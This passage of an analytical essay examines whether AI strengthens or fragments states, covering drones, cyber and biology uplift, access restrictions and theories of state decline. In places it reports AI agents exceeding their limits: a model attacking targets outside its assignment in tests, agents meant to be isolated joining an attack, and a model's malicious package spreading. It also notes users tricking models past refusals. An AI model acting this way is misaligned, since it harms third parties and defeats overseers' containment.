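The organisation also wants to extend Community Notes to the whole internet, with AI predicting which notes readers will find helpful so that they can appear sooner. That would solve the delay, but at least at first, notes would appear based on a prediction, before people had agreed on them. If the prediction were wrong about one camp, its members would have good reason to see the notes as propaganda. A cautious version would mark such notes as provisional and remove them unless raters from both sides approved them within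 a day or so.

### What to measure before and after

A platform that adopts notes should first record how many views misleading posts receive and how many of those views come before any correction. It should then withhold notes from a random share of users and compare the two groups. Counting the notes shown is not enough, because even many notes achieve very little if they arrive after everyone has read the posts.

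The wording of the survey matters too. Wojcik and colleagues found that notes clearly reduced people's agreement with a misleading claim but had no significant effect on whether they said the post was accurate. They suspected that some people accept the correction and still feel the post expresses a larger truth. A platform that asked only about accuracy would wrongly conclude that its notes had failed.

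The platform should break down its results by camp. If one side's raters are leaving, or if only one side trusts the tool, the average can improve even though the tool no longer helps the camps agree. The platform should also publish how many notes disappear after being shown and how often it detects groups coordinating their ratings.

A city has fewer people to study. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment needs about 6,400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 1.5 points. A city that surveys 200 participants about their feelings will learn almost nothing about effects that small. It should concentrate on outcomes it can observe directly.

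Before a consultation, the organiser should write down the options it is willing to adopt, ask each camp what it believes about the main checkable facts, and ask participants whether they would accept a decision that went against them. It can then assign participants at random to an AI mediator or a trained human mediator. Afterwards, it should repeat the questions, including to people who dropped out, and record whether the final statement ruled out any of the options.

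The most important results, which come months later, are whether the council did what the group recommended and whether the people who lost obeyed the decision or went to court, blocked the road or stopped paying.

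## Whether AI lets small groups defy the state, and how access can be limited

People who lose a vote or a court case usually comply, partly because the government could force them to. The tools of force, such as aircraft, spy agencies and weapons laboratories, cost more than almost any group inside a country can raise, so a government with a steady tax income can outspend the factions it faces. Some writers argue that AI will end this advantage by making force and expertise cheap, so that factions that now have to bargain with the state could ignore it.

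### Power at a lower price

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Michael Bhaskar and Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft's AI division. The two argue that governments and rich elites used to have the most powerful technologies largely to themselves, because an aircraft carrier or a nuclear plant is so hard to build. They expect AI and synthetic biology (the design of new genes and organisms) to be cheap enough for nearly everyone. In a PoliticsHome article, *Policymakers need a plan to contain AI or risk dire consequences*, Suleyman predicted that the "cost" of power would fall faster than ever before and threaten the foundations of the nation state.

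In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, an essay in The New Atlantis, the political scientist Stephen Sims (2026) applies the argument to weapons. He describes how, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and hit bombers as far away as Siberia, and Israel launched drones from inside Iran against radar and missile sites. AI helped Israel choose its targets and helped the Ukrainian drones recognise the bombers. Sims expects rebels and terrorists to get similar weapons, so that distance will no longer protect a country's bases and power stations. He thinks weak states would lose control of whole regions to warlords or companies, and strong states would survive by watching everyone.

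Both of his examples are state operations. Ukraine's took about eighteen months to prepare and relied on a professional intelligence service, so it is weak evidence about what a militia could do.

Suleyman defines power as the ability to achieve goals, but his argument also overlooks that many goals conflict. Suppose a government has 100 times as much force as a faction, and AI multiplies both by ten. The faction can now do ten times as much damage, but it is no closer to holding a province, because the government is still 100 times stronger. A faction has to gain on the state to take territory, but a group that wants to kill a great many people only has to reach a certain level of ability, and the state's greater strength may not help once it does. The danger of mass killing grows with the number of groups that reach that level, even if every state keeps its lead.

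### Why the balance differs between weapons

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. Suppose each dollar a faction spends on drones forces the government to spend $10 to protect one target. A government with 100 times the faction's budget can easily afford that. But if it must protect 50 targets because it can't tell which one the faction will choose, it needs $500 for each of the faction's dollars, five times as much as it has.

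Drones are hard to defend against because each site needs its own jammers, nets or guns. An army can protect a large base well and still lose trucks and small outposts every week.

Software is different because a repair can be copied with almost no effort. Once engineers have fixed a flaw, every machine that installs the update is safe from it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that extra effort on both sides can therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it separately with equally good tools. Attackers can use any flaw they find that defenders have not repaired.

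| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools help attackers only until each side finds half of the flaws. Better tools keep helping attackers if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find. Both sides may use the same AI model and find the same flaws, which is good for defenders. But many hospitals and water companies run old software that nobody updates, so the second case is closer to the truth for them.

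An infection released as a weapon can spread from person to person without further effort by the attacker, whereas health workers have to give each vaccine dose individually. Attackers therefore have a large advantage once they have a working weapon, so most of the protection has to come earlier, while the weapon is still hard to make. A faction that wants to govern people has little use for a disease that would also infect its own supporters, except as a threat. A group that wants destruction for its own sake is a greater worry.

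### Drones in the hands of armed groups

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, found in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. In Colombia, drone attacks rose from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025, according to ACLED figures in The Guardian. The Colombian defence ministry counted 61 and 333, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but both counts show a large increase.

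States often pass on drone skills to armed groups. Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* reports a spokesman's claim that Ukrainians trained members of a separatist group in northern Mali for 30 days in 2023. Goxho (2026) also describes Ukrainian specialists training the group to fight Russian forces there, though Ukraine's government denies supporting armed groups in the region. In *Cárteles, insurgentes y terroristas*, an ACLED analyst told Europa Press that gangs in Haiti began using drones just after the state and its private contractors did.

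Other groups manage without a state. An Islamic State affiliate in Nigeria now makes armed drones in its own workshops, according to a think-tank report that the Associated Press covered in *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026). The affiliate still gets money and technical training from Islamic State's central leadership, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

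Very little of this depends on AI. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, networks that share it and improvised production. People steer most of the drones by radio. Asharq Al-Awsat mentions an earlier study which found that militants in Nigeria routinely use AI, including for battlefield planning, but nobody has shown how much it helps them. AI could matter more when drones can steer themselves, because jamming the radio link to a pilot would no longer stop them.

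### How Myanmar's army caught up

Myanmar is the best test so far of whether cheap drones let small groups beat a state. After the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, new armed groups joined older ethnic movements in fighting it. They had few guns, while the army had jets, helicopters and about 350,000 personnel. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the groups' first reported drone attack to December 2021 and counts more than 2,100 by mid-2025.

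*How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) describes how Chinese farm drones gave the rebels an air force. Three ethnic armies bought them in bulk and used them in a large offensive in late 2023. By the end of 2024, resistance groups had seized more than 40 per cent of the country, and the army had stable control of only about a fifth.

The army then copied the rebels. It bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones in mid-2024, set up a drone command and distributed better jammers. China, which feared for its investments if the army fell, restricted exports of drones and parts to the rebels. Su Mon Thant, who wrote the ACLED report, says in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* that the army can order a thousand drones while the rebels are trying to get two. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* records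 55 drone strikes in the first eight weeks of 2026, 40 of them by the army.

Cheap drones gave the rebels an advantage for about three years, until the richer army adopted them too. But the army couldn't use its new advantage to take control of the country. Arnold reports that by August 2025 it had retaken some important towns and highways, but not most of the towns it had lost or the countryside around them. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) concluded in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that the army had reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it.

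Both sides needed people as well as machines. Drones weakened the army's bases, but rebel infantry usually had to capture them. Drones also did not make up for the rebels' shortage of ammunition or their lack of commanders who could lead a long campaign. The army was exhausted, but it gained more than 60,000 recruits after it introduced conscription. The BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes* reports that insurgents named these recruits as one reason the war had turned against them.

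Machines may need fewer people to run them in future. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes an attack in December 2024 in which a Ukrainian brigade used machines to overrun Russian positions, clear mines and set up a defensive line, with none of its soldiers on the battlefield. The soldiers still had to steer the machines from elsewhere, and a trench is much easier to hold than a town. Whoever governs a town needs people to collect taxes, settle quarrels and report strangers. AI could take over some of that work, especially surveillance, but a faction that most residents hate would still have to guard everything it owned.

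### What the cyber and biology tests show

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that new models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. In September 2026 it published results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters that block cyber requests switched off. According to The Next Web, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs the model, without being asked, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment through software they relied on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs.

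These results show that a model can carry out a difficult attack largely by itself, so a faction would need fewer skilled hackers. They also show why such a model could be a liability. If a militia's AI agent attacks a foreign bank that nobody told it to target, the militia may soon find itself in conflict with a foreign government.

Breaking into a network also doesn't give a group control of territory. When Russian hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours. Theft may be more useful to a faction than sabotage. North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025, enough to pay a large militia for years.

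The best evidence for biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. This difference is far too small to show an effect in either direction.

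The trial is weaker evidence of safety than this result suggests, because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

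These volunteers worked alone and could not ask anyone for help, whereas an organised faction could recruit trained biologists, divide the work and continue for years. Experts may also gain more from AI than beginners do, as Hong and colleagues suggest, because they can recognise a wrong answer. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A faction would have to acquire these without attracting attention and then combine the separate steps into one process, which the trial didn't require.

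Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had plenty of money and trained staff but failed in its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI adviser might have corrected some of the sect's mistakes. No public trial has tested how much AI helps a well-funded team with some training, although such a team is the most dangerous kind of user.

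### Does scarce computing power protect states?

Few factions could afford the data centres that train leading models, but any of them can download an open-weight model. Running the largest of these models takes a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a movement that taxes a district could afford.

Training a model to any given level of ability also gets cheaper over time. Anson Ho and colleagues, many of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to one sixty-fourth in four years. States and large companies stay ahead because they have more computing power, which lets them train better models and run far more copies. That lead may be decisive in a fight over territory, but it does little to stop a group that needs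 only one dangerous skill.

### How much time restricted access buys

Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, proposes "containment", the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage. Bhaskar and Suleyman propose ten layers of containment, from technical safety measures to international treaties. One layer uses choke points to give regulators and defensive technology more time, so it matters how much time they provide.

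OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example of staged access, in which a developer opens a model to some users before others or gives different users different versions. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber attack, the highest level in its safety rules. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI planned to offer it to paying subscribers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber abilities, though OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

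A head start of a few days gives defenders almost no time, so nearly all of the protection comes from the model's refusals and from limiting the full version to approved customers. Users may find ways to trick the model into helping, and thieves could steal a customer's login or the model itself. Even if none of that happens, the restriction loses much of its value when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, because users can train it to stop refusing.

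Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is the same for cyber skills, anyone will be able to download a model with abilities like Astra's around the start of 2027. The estimate is for general ability, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

Whether four months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. If a software company repairs half of its remaining known flaws every month, only 6 per cent will be left when the open-weight model arrives. If it takes six months to repair half, 63 per cent will be left. A hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years will have replaced only about 3 per cent of it in four months. Biological defences are also slow. Even the first Covid vaccines, which scientists developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from publication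 of the virus's genetic sequence to the first Western approvals.

Giving defenders access first makes better use of the time. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose an old tool finds 50 per cent of them and a new one finds 90 per cent. If attackers get the new tool first, and defenders repair everything they find with the old one, attackers have 45 usable flaws. If defenders get the new tool first and repair everything they find, attackers have 5 usable flaws with the old tool and 9 once they get the new one too.

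Deciding who counts as a defender is the hard part. Large technology companies are easy to approve and have engineers who can use the model. A water company in a poor country may have neither the staff nor the contacts, so it would gain more from ready-made fixes than from access to the model. Government security agencies both attack and defend, so a developer that gives them early access strengthens their attacks as well as their defences.

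### Physical bottlenecks and open-weight limits

Controls on physical goods can keep limiting access after any lead in software is gone. ACLED found that farm drones Myanmar's rebels could buy for about $3,000 in 2023 now cost around $6,250, partly because China restricted exports and closed some border crossings, and partly because of inflation and a weak currency. The controls worked because China makes so many of the parts and wanted the army to survive. They would be harder to apply to the Nigerian group, whose supply network, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, runs through Lagos, Kano and Dubai and overlaps with legitimate trade.

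Screening is most promising in biology. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, but most countries do not require these checks, so a buyer can look for a company that doesn't do them. Hong and colleagues supplied their volunteers with materials that a real group would have to buy, and each purchase is a chance to detect the group. Screening also works whichever AI model the buyer has used, so governments should require it before they put much effort into restricting the biological advice that AI models give.

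Limits on open-weight release have greater drawbacks. Universities, small companies and poorer countries use these models because they can inspect them and run them without anyone's permission. A sensible limit would apply only to models that show a seriously dangerous ability in tests before release, and would delay their release rather than ban it. If defenders need six months to repair half of their flaws, extending the gap from four months to twelve would reduce the share of flaws left unrepaired from 63 to 25 per cent.

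But one country can't impose that delay alone. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so an American rule would mainly change whose models people download. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) make a similar objection to Suleyman's reliance on the nation state in their review of his book, *The Coming Wave*. They argue that containment has to be international, even if that means states give up some sovereignty.

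### The cost of leaving a few in control

Each of these controls gives more power to whoever runs it. If the best models stay with a few firms and governments, an AI-enabled coup becomes easier. Citizens may also have less power to resist. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that governments originally gave people political rights partly because they needed soldiers, and that robots would reduce this need.

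Myanmar shows that the state is not always the side to protect. China's export controls helped a junta that had overthrown an elected government and was bombing schools and hospitals. A worldwide rule that kept military AI from all non-state groups would have helped the junta too. ACLED found that government forces took part in 74 per cent of violent events worldwide in 2025, the highest share since its global records began.

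The case for restriction is therefore strongest for weapons that could kill huge numbers of people, because even one failure would be unacceptable and hardly anyone has a legitimate use for them. It is much weaker for drones and general-purpose models, which help people resist tyrants as well as lawful governments. Cyber tools fall in between, since defenders need the same abilities as attackers.

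Developers can limit their own power by publishing the test results that justify a restriction on access, letting an outside body hear appeals from people they turn away, and giving several independent institutions full access. They should also set an end date for the restriction, because once an open-weight model with the same ability is available, refusing requests mostly hinders people who obey the rules.

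## Whether automation loosens the ties that hold a state together

A state can also break up without anyone attacking it. Citizens provide taxes, workers and soldiers in return for protection, courts and services. If AI allows either side to manage without the other, people may stop funding or using common institutions, and companies, cities or rich families could take over the state's work.

### Hammond's theory of the shrinking state

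In *AI and Leviathan*, a set of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond starts from transaction costs, the time and money people spend on finding partners, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because employing someone is often cheaper than contracting with an outsider and monitoring the result. Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. A factory could in principle negotiate with each neighbour over its smoke, but thousands of separate bargains would cost too much, so the government taxes the smoke instead. If AI agents could strike those bargains cheaply, people would need the government less.

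But easier monitoring has made governments bigger in the past. Hammond cites work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines reached more of the country, politicians could watch distant officials more closely, and the federal bureaucracy grew. AI makes monitoring easier still, so this evidence seems to count against the idea that the state will shrink.

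Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken anyway, because companies adopt AI faster than governments do and constitutional rights limit what the state may monitor. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution would let an accused person refuse the test, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a job interview. American law bans employers from forcing lie detector tests on workers, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce the ban against secret tests.

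Private providers could then offer things that governments can't. An airport scans and searches everyone who enters, and people accept this because they can choose not to fly. Hammond expects gated communities, private schools and arbitration companies to offer similar bargains, each with its own mix of rules and services. His example is New York, where he says taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years as passengers moved to Uber and Lyft. He calls this a small change of regime, from a public commission to private platforms, although the same commission licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set a minimum rate of pay.

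### An America of walled cities

In his third essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in September 2023, Hammond turns the theory into a story with dated events. He assumes that the US government changes little or not at all, so the story is more a warning about inaction than a forecast of the most likely future.

In the story, AI matches people at most tasks by about 2029 and many office jobs disappear. Tax revenue falls in the early 2030s because income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's finances harder to audit. AI-assisted lawsuits overload the courts, so civil and commercial disputes go to private arbitrators, whose AI judges can rule in an afternoon. Federal inspectors still visit farms and workplaces, but consumers trust private safety ratings more.

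Cheap robots arrive in the late 2030s. Families leave public schools for AI tutors and high-tech boarding schools, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras, and the federal government mostly manages contracts with technology companies. After 2040, many cities become company towns that pay for security out of land rents, scan vehicles at checkpoints and test sewage for engineered germs. Militias threaten anyone who stays in the countryside. America would count as a failed state without its scattered small jurisdictions, some of which flourish. Its army deals almost entirely with threats at home, including a growing number of sovereignty movements. By then, no authority could stop the engineers in one rich free city from switching on a superintelligent machine.

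This is an absent Leviathan with some wealthy enclaves. Hammond gives good reason to doubt that it would last. In the previous essay he argues that small competing jurisdictions tend to merge or conquer each other, which is how Europe's modern states formed, and in the story he calls America's condition unstable. It is also hard to see why a national army would leave the richest cities untaxed, since a walled city with a few gates and one large data centre is much easier to tax than millions of scattered households.

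### The predictions for 2024 to 2027

The story's first period has more than a year left, but events up to October 2026 are enough to judge most of its predictions.

Hammond expected AI to produce the vast majority of internet content, a prediction that looks only partly right. The marketing company Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles, and that the share had hardly changed since 2024. However, its figures depend on an imperfect detection program and leave out video and social media.

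He also expected shared narratives to break down, leaving the public confused, panicked and entertained. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, which is well short of panic. Shared narratives haven't broken down either, at least not on the scale he and Kokotajlo expected.

As Hammond predicted, news organisations and Hollywood were the first to turn on AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in 2025. This was easy to predict, because Hollywood's writers were already on strike when the essay came out. Hammond also predicted a "twilight of copyright", but that looks further off, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books.

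Companies have adopted language models roughly as he predicted, but they have not cut jobs on the scale of the late-1990s downsizing he used as a comparison. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, while the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37 per cent. Young workers seem to have lost the most. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

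Hammond's boldest prediction was that weakly agentic AIs would leak onto the internet and infect computers, reminding experts of the Morris worm, which spread to perhaps 6,000 machines in 1988. Hammond was right that agents would get out, but nothing has yet spread by itself across the internet as the Morris worm did. METR (August 2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated for a test, joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 systems.

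The global rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications that he predicted has not happened so far. Governments have put public money into AI, and the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but the leading American AI companies are still privately owned.

Websites have started to block bots, as he expected. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. He also thought proof that a user is human would become normal in private channels, but it is still rare. The best-known scheme, World (formerly Worldcoin), had verified fewer than 20 million people by late 2025.

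His last prediction, that science would start to accelerate, looks right for mathematics but is harder to judge in other fields. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that many of the papers come with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warns that others could contain errors.

Hammond therefore predicted technology and business better than governments and public opinion. His assumption that the biggest models would be easy to control in later years already looks doubtful. None of this tests his main claim, because he dates the collapse of tax collection and the courts to the 2030s.

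### Elites who no longer need workers

In Hammond's account, government fails because powerful AI spreads faster than government can adapt. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a danger that comes from concentration instead. He calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome.

In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some of their wealth and power because strikes and riots threatened their safety and their factories. They also paid for schools and hospitals because they needed skilled, healthy workers. Even a feudal lord depended on peasants to grow his food and on stewards and clerks to run his estate. Carvalho argues that AI and robots could end this dependence for the first time. Elites would then gain nothing from public education, pensions or a basic income, and surveillance and robot police would protect them from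 anyone who objected.

Workers could lose their leverage faster than machines improve. Suppose a program that once outperformed half of all programmers improves until it outperforms 85 per cent of them. Fewer students will then bother to learn programming, so the program might outperform 95 per cent of the next generation without improving further.

The rich would also withdraw from the market. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays workers and buys food and clothes, and the state taxes those transactions. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its household, the state has no sales or wages left to tax. It loses revenue just when more people need welfare payments, and only the elite benefit from services such as medical research.

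Cheap AI would not prevent this. If anyone could run a highly capable model at home, the leading AI companies would lose much of their power, but people who already had land and money could still replace workers with machines.

The idea of a self-sufficient household is the weakest part of the argument. Carvalho notes elsewhere in his paper that one Taiwanese company makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. A family that needs those chips has to trade, and a state can tax trade. The family also needs protection for its land title, and if it relies on its own robots instead of a court, it has to fear every neighbour with more robots. Elites therefore have a selfish reason to keep a state, though that state need not be democratic.

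### A stronger state with less need of its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also start from the state's dependence on people, but they expect the state to survive very well without it. They describe three ways governments need people. Citizens pay most taxes, so a government gains when they are educated and productive. Soldiers and police may stop supporting a ruler who does too much harm to their families. Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion, which softens rules that would otherwise be intolerable.

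AI could replace people in all three roles. Crime and petty corruption might fall, services might get faster, and elections could continue. But politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain laws, citizens would struggle to understand or challenge decisions, and the security services could stop a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between countries would push governments this way even if nobody planned it.

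An example shows why the state might end up richer or poorer. Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. It taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 15 per cent. Automation then cuts the workers' share of output to a fifth.

| | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation, output 100 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| After, output 120 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
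| After, output 200 | 12 | 24 | 36 |

At these tax rates, revenue falls unless output grows by at least a third. Hammond and Carvalho fear an outcome like the one in the middle row. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the bottom row, where the government has 50% more revenue but only a third of it comes from taxing wages.

Their main evidence for what happens next is the "rentier state", a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to please taxpayers. Research on oil is less clear than this comparison suggests. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth went with less democracy, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which covered a much longer period, found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil also suggests another way a state could fragment, because people fight over the places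 the money comes from. Control of oil was one of the issues when Biafra tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967. If a government lived on taxes from a few data centres, the regions that had them would have a similar reason to leave.

### How to tell which account is right

All three accounts predict that ordinary people's work will matter less and that wages will shrink as a share of income, but they differ on who gains the power that citizens lose.

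| | Hammond | Carvalho | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | Companies, cities and neighbourhoods | A small elite | The state and its AI systems |
| Tax revenue | Falls | Falls | Can rise, but depends less on citizens |
| Public services | People leave for private ones | Elites stop paying for them | May improve |
| Security | Those who can afford it buy their own | Elites use machines against dissent | The state becomes much stronger |

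Only Hammond's outcome is clearly fragmentation. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the opposite. Carvalho's outcome may or may not count as fragmentation, depending on whether the rich enclaves still accept a common court.

Whether AI weakens the state or makes it despotic may depend on who adopts it first. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of decisions. If individuals and private groups adopt it faster than government agencies, they can hide money, invent identities and overwhelm officials, leaving an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. If the state gets ahead, it can watch everyone and become a despotic Leviathan. Hammond's co-authorship suggests that he no longer treats a weakened state as the default.

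Buying the technology is only part of adopting it. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in dealing with them because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's warnings.

Four kinds of data would help to separate the accounts, and none shows a clear break so far.

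Tax receipts from labour would show whether the process has begun. Individual income tax and payroll tax brought in about 84 per cent of US federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 80 per cent in 2015, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Some of the income tax falls on investments, but payroll tax, which falls only on work, still provides about a third of federal revenue. Wages are less secure. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60 per cent for over a century, but a narrower official measure, of non-farm businesses, fell to about 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since 1947. Much of that decline came before language models existed.

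How much the state collects is a better test of these accounts than where the money comes from. If wages shrink while total revenue grows faster than the economy, Kulveit and colleagues' account looks right. If revenue falls too, analysts should check whether the tax office has lost staff. The share of individual returns audited by the US Internal Revenue Service fell from 0.9 per cent for 2010 to 0.25 per cent for 2019, mainly because of budget cuts, and the agency lost about a quarter of its workers in 2025.

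Court backlogs should grow if Hammond is right and shrink if AI makes the state more efficient. In England and Wales, the Crown Court had about 80,000 open cases in September 2025, roughly twice as many as before the pandemic. But these are criminal cases, and the causes include the pandemic, a lawyers' strike and limits on court time, so the increase is little evidence of how AI affects lawsuits. Civil claims by people without lawyers would be a better measure. Even a small rise in claims could create a growing backlog. A court that can decide 100 cases a month and receives 95 keeps up, but if AI raises claims by 10 per cent, the backlog grows by 54 cases a year unless judges also work faster, and a 10 per cent increase in their speed would be enough to prevent it.

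The effect on public services depends on who stops using them. Hammond expects ordinary families to leave, while Carvalho's theory predicts that the rich will leave public services and then cut their funding. About 3.4 per cent of American children were learning at home in the 2022–23 school year, up from 2.8 per cent four years earlier, a small rise caused mostly by the pandemic.

The United States has more private guards (around 1.2 million) than police officers and detectives (about 800,000), but most guards watch shops and offices and call the police when something serious happens. Hammond's theory would gain support if guards began to make arrests and settle disputes themselves, or if neighbourhoods that hired them stopped paying for the police.

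### AI inside public administration

Kulveit and colleagues warn that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe. Each existing proposal would repair one tie between the state and its citizens, and several could make the state despotic.

The most direct answer to Hammond's story is to make public agencies as capable as private ones, so that people get something for their taxes. Bullock and colleagues want hybrid offices in which AI does much of the analysis and people remain responsible for the judgement. According to research they draw on, today's AI should decide alone only when a task is simple, clear and repetitive. They think better AI could also make agencies fairer. The American tax agency audits many poor working families, and disproportionately Black single mothers, partly because its software can handle only simple returns. More capable systems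 could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, also proposes limiting how much AI may do by itself in government and keeping records of how it reached each decision. The records would give citizens something to appeal against and help courts and journalists find mistakes that affect thousands of people.

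Human oversight can easily become a formality. An official who must approve 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. In the second half of the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human checking. A simple program spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, calculated that many had been overpaid welfare, and billed them. The government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people without a legal basis. The harm came from the state misusing its power rather than lacking it, and more capable software would not have made the scheme lawful.

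Efficient enforcement can be oppressive even when the software applies the law correctly. Bullock and colleagues use the example of Tesla, which had to recall its self-driving software in 2022 because the software rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Many laws are tolerable only because officials ignore minor breaches. Before a government automates a rule, it should decide whether it wants everyone to obey the rule every time.

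### Several suppliers

If one company's model drafts rules, assesses claims and advises ministers, that company's choices about what the model will and won't do become part of government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say this transfers authority from elected officials to developers, and recommend that agencies buy models from several developers. Having several suppliers would restore voters' control over the rules, because a government could replace one that ignored its instructions.

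As with military AI, different suppliers may still share the same flaws. Switching is also expensive once an agency has built its work around one system, so a second contract helps little unless staff regularly run real cases through both. Carvalho wants democracies outside the United States to go further and develop "sovereign" AI that they own, partly so that American companies could not cut them off. But a developer that refuses to help with mass surveillance can obstruct a despot as well as an elected government, and a state avoids that obstacle if it owns its model or can always find a more obliging supplier. Courts and parliaments would then have to set the limits.

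### New forms of participation

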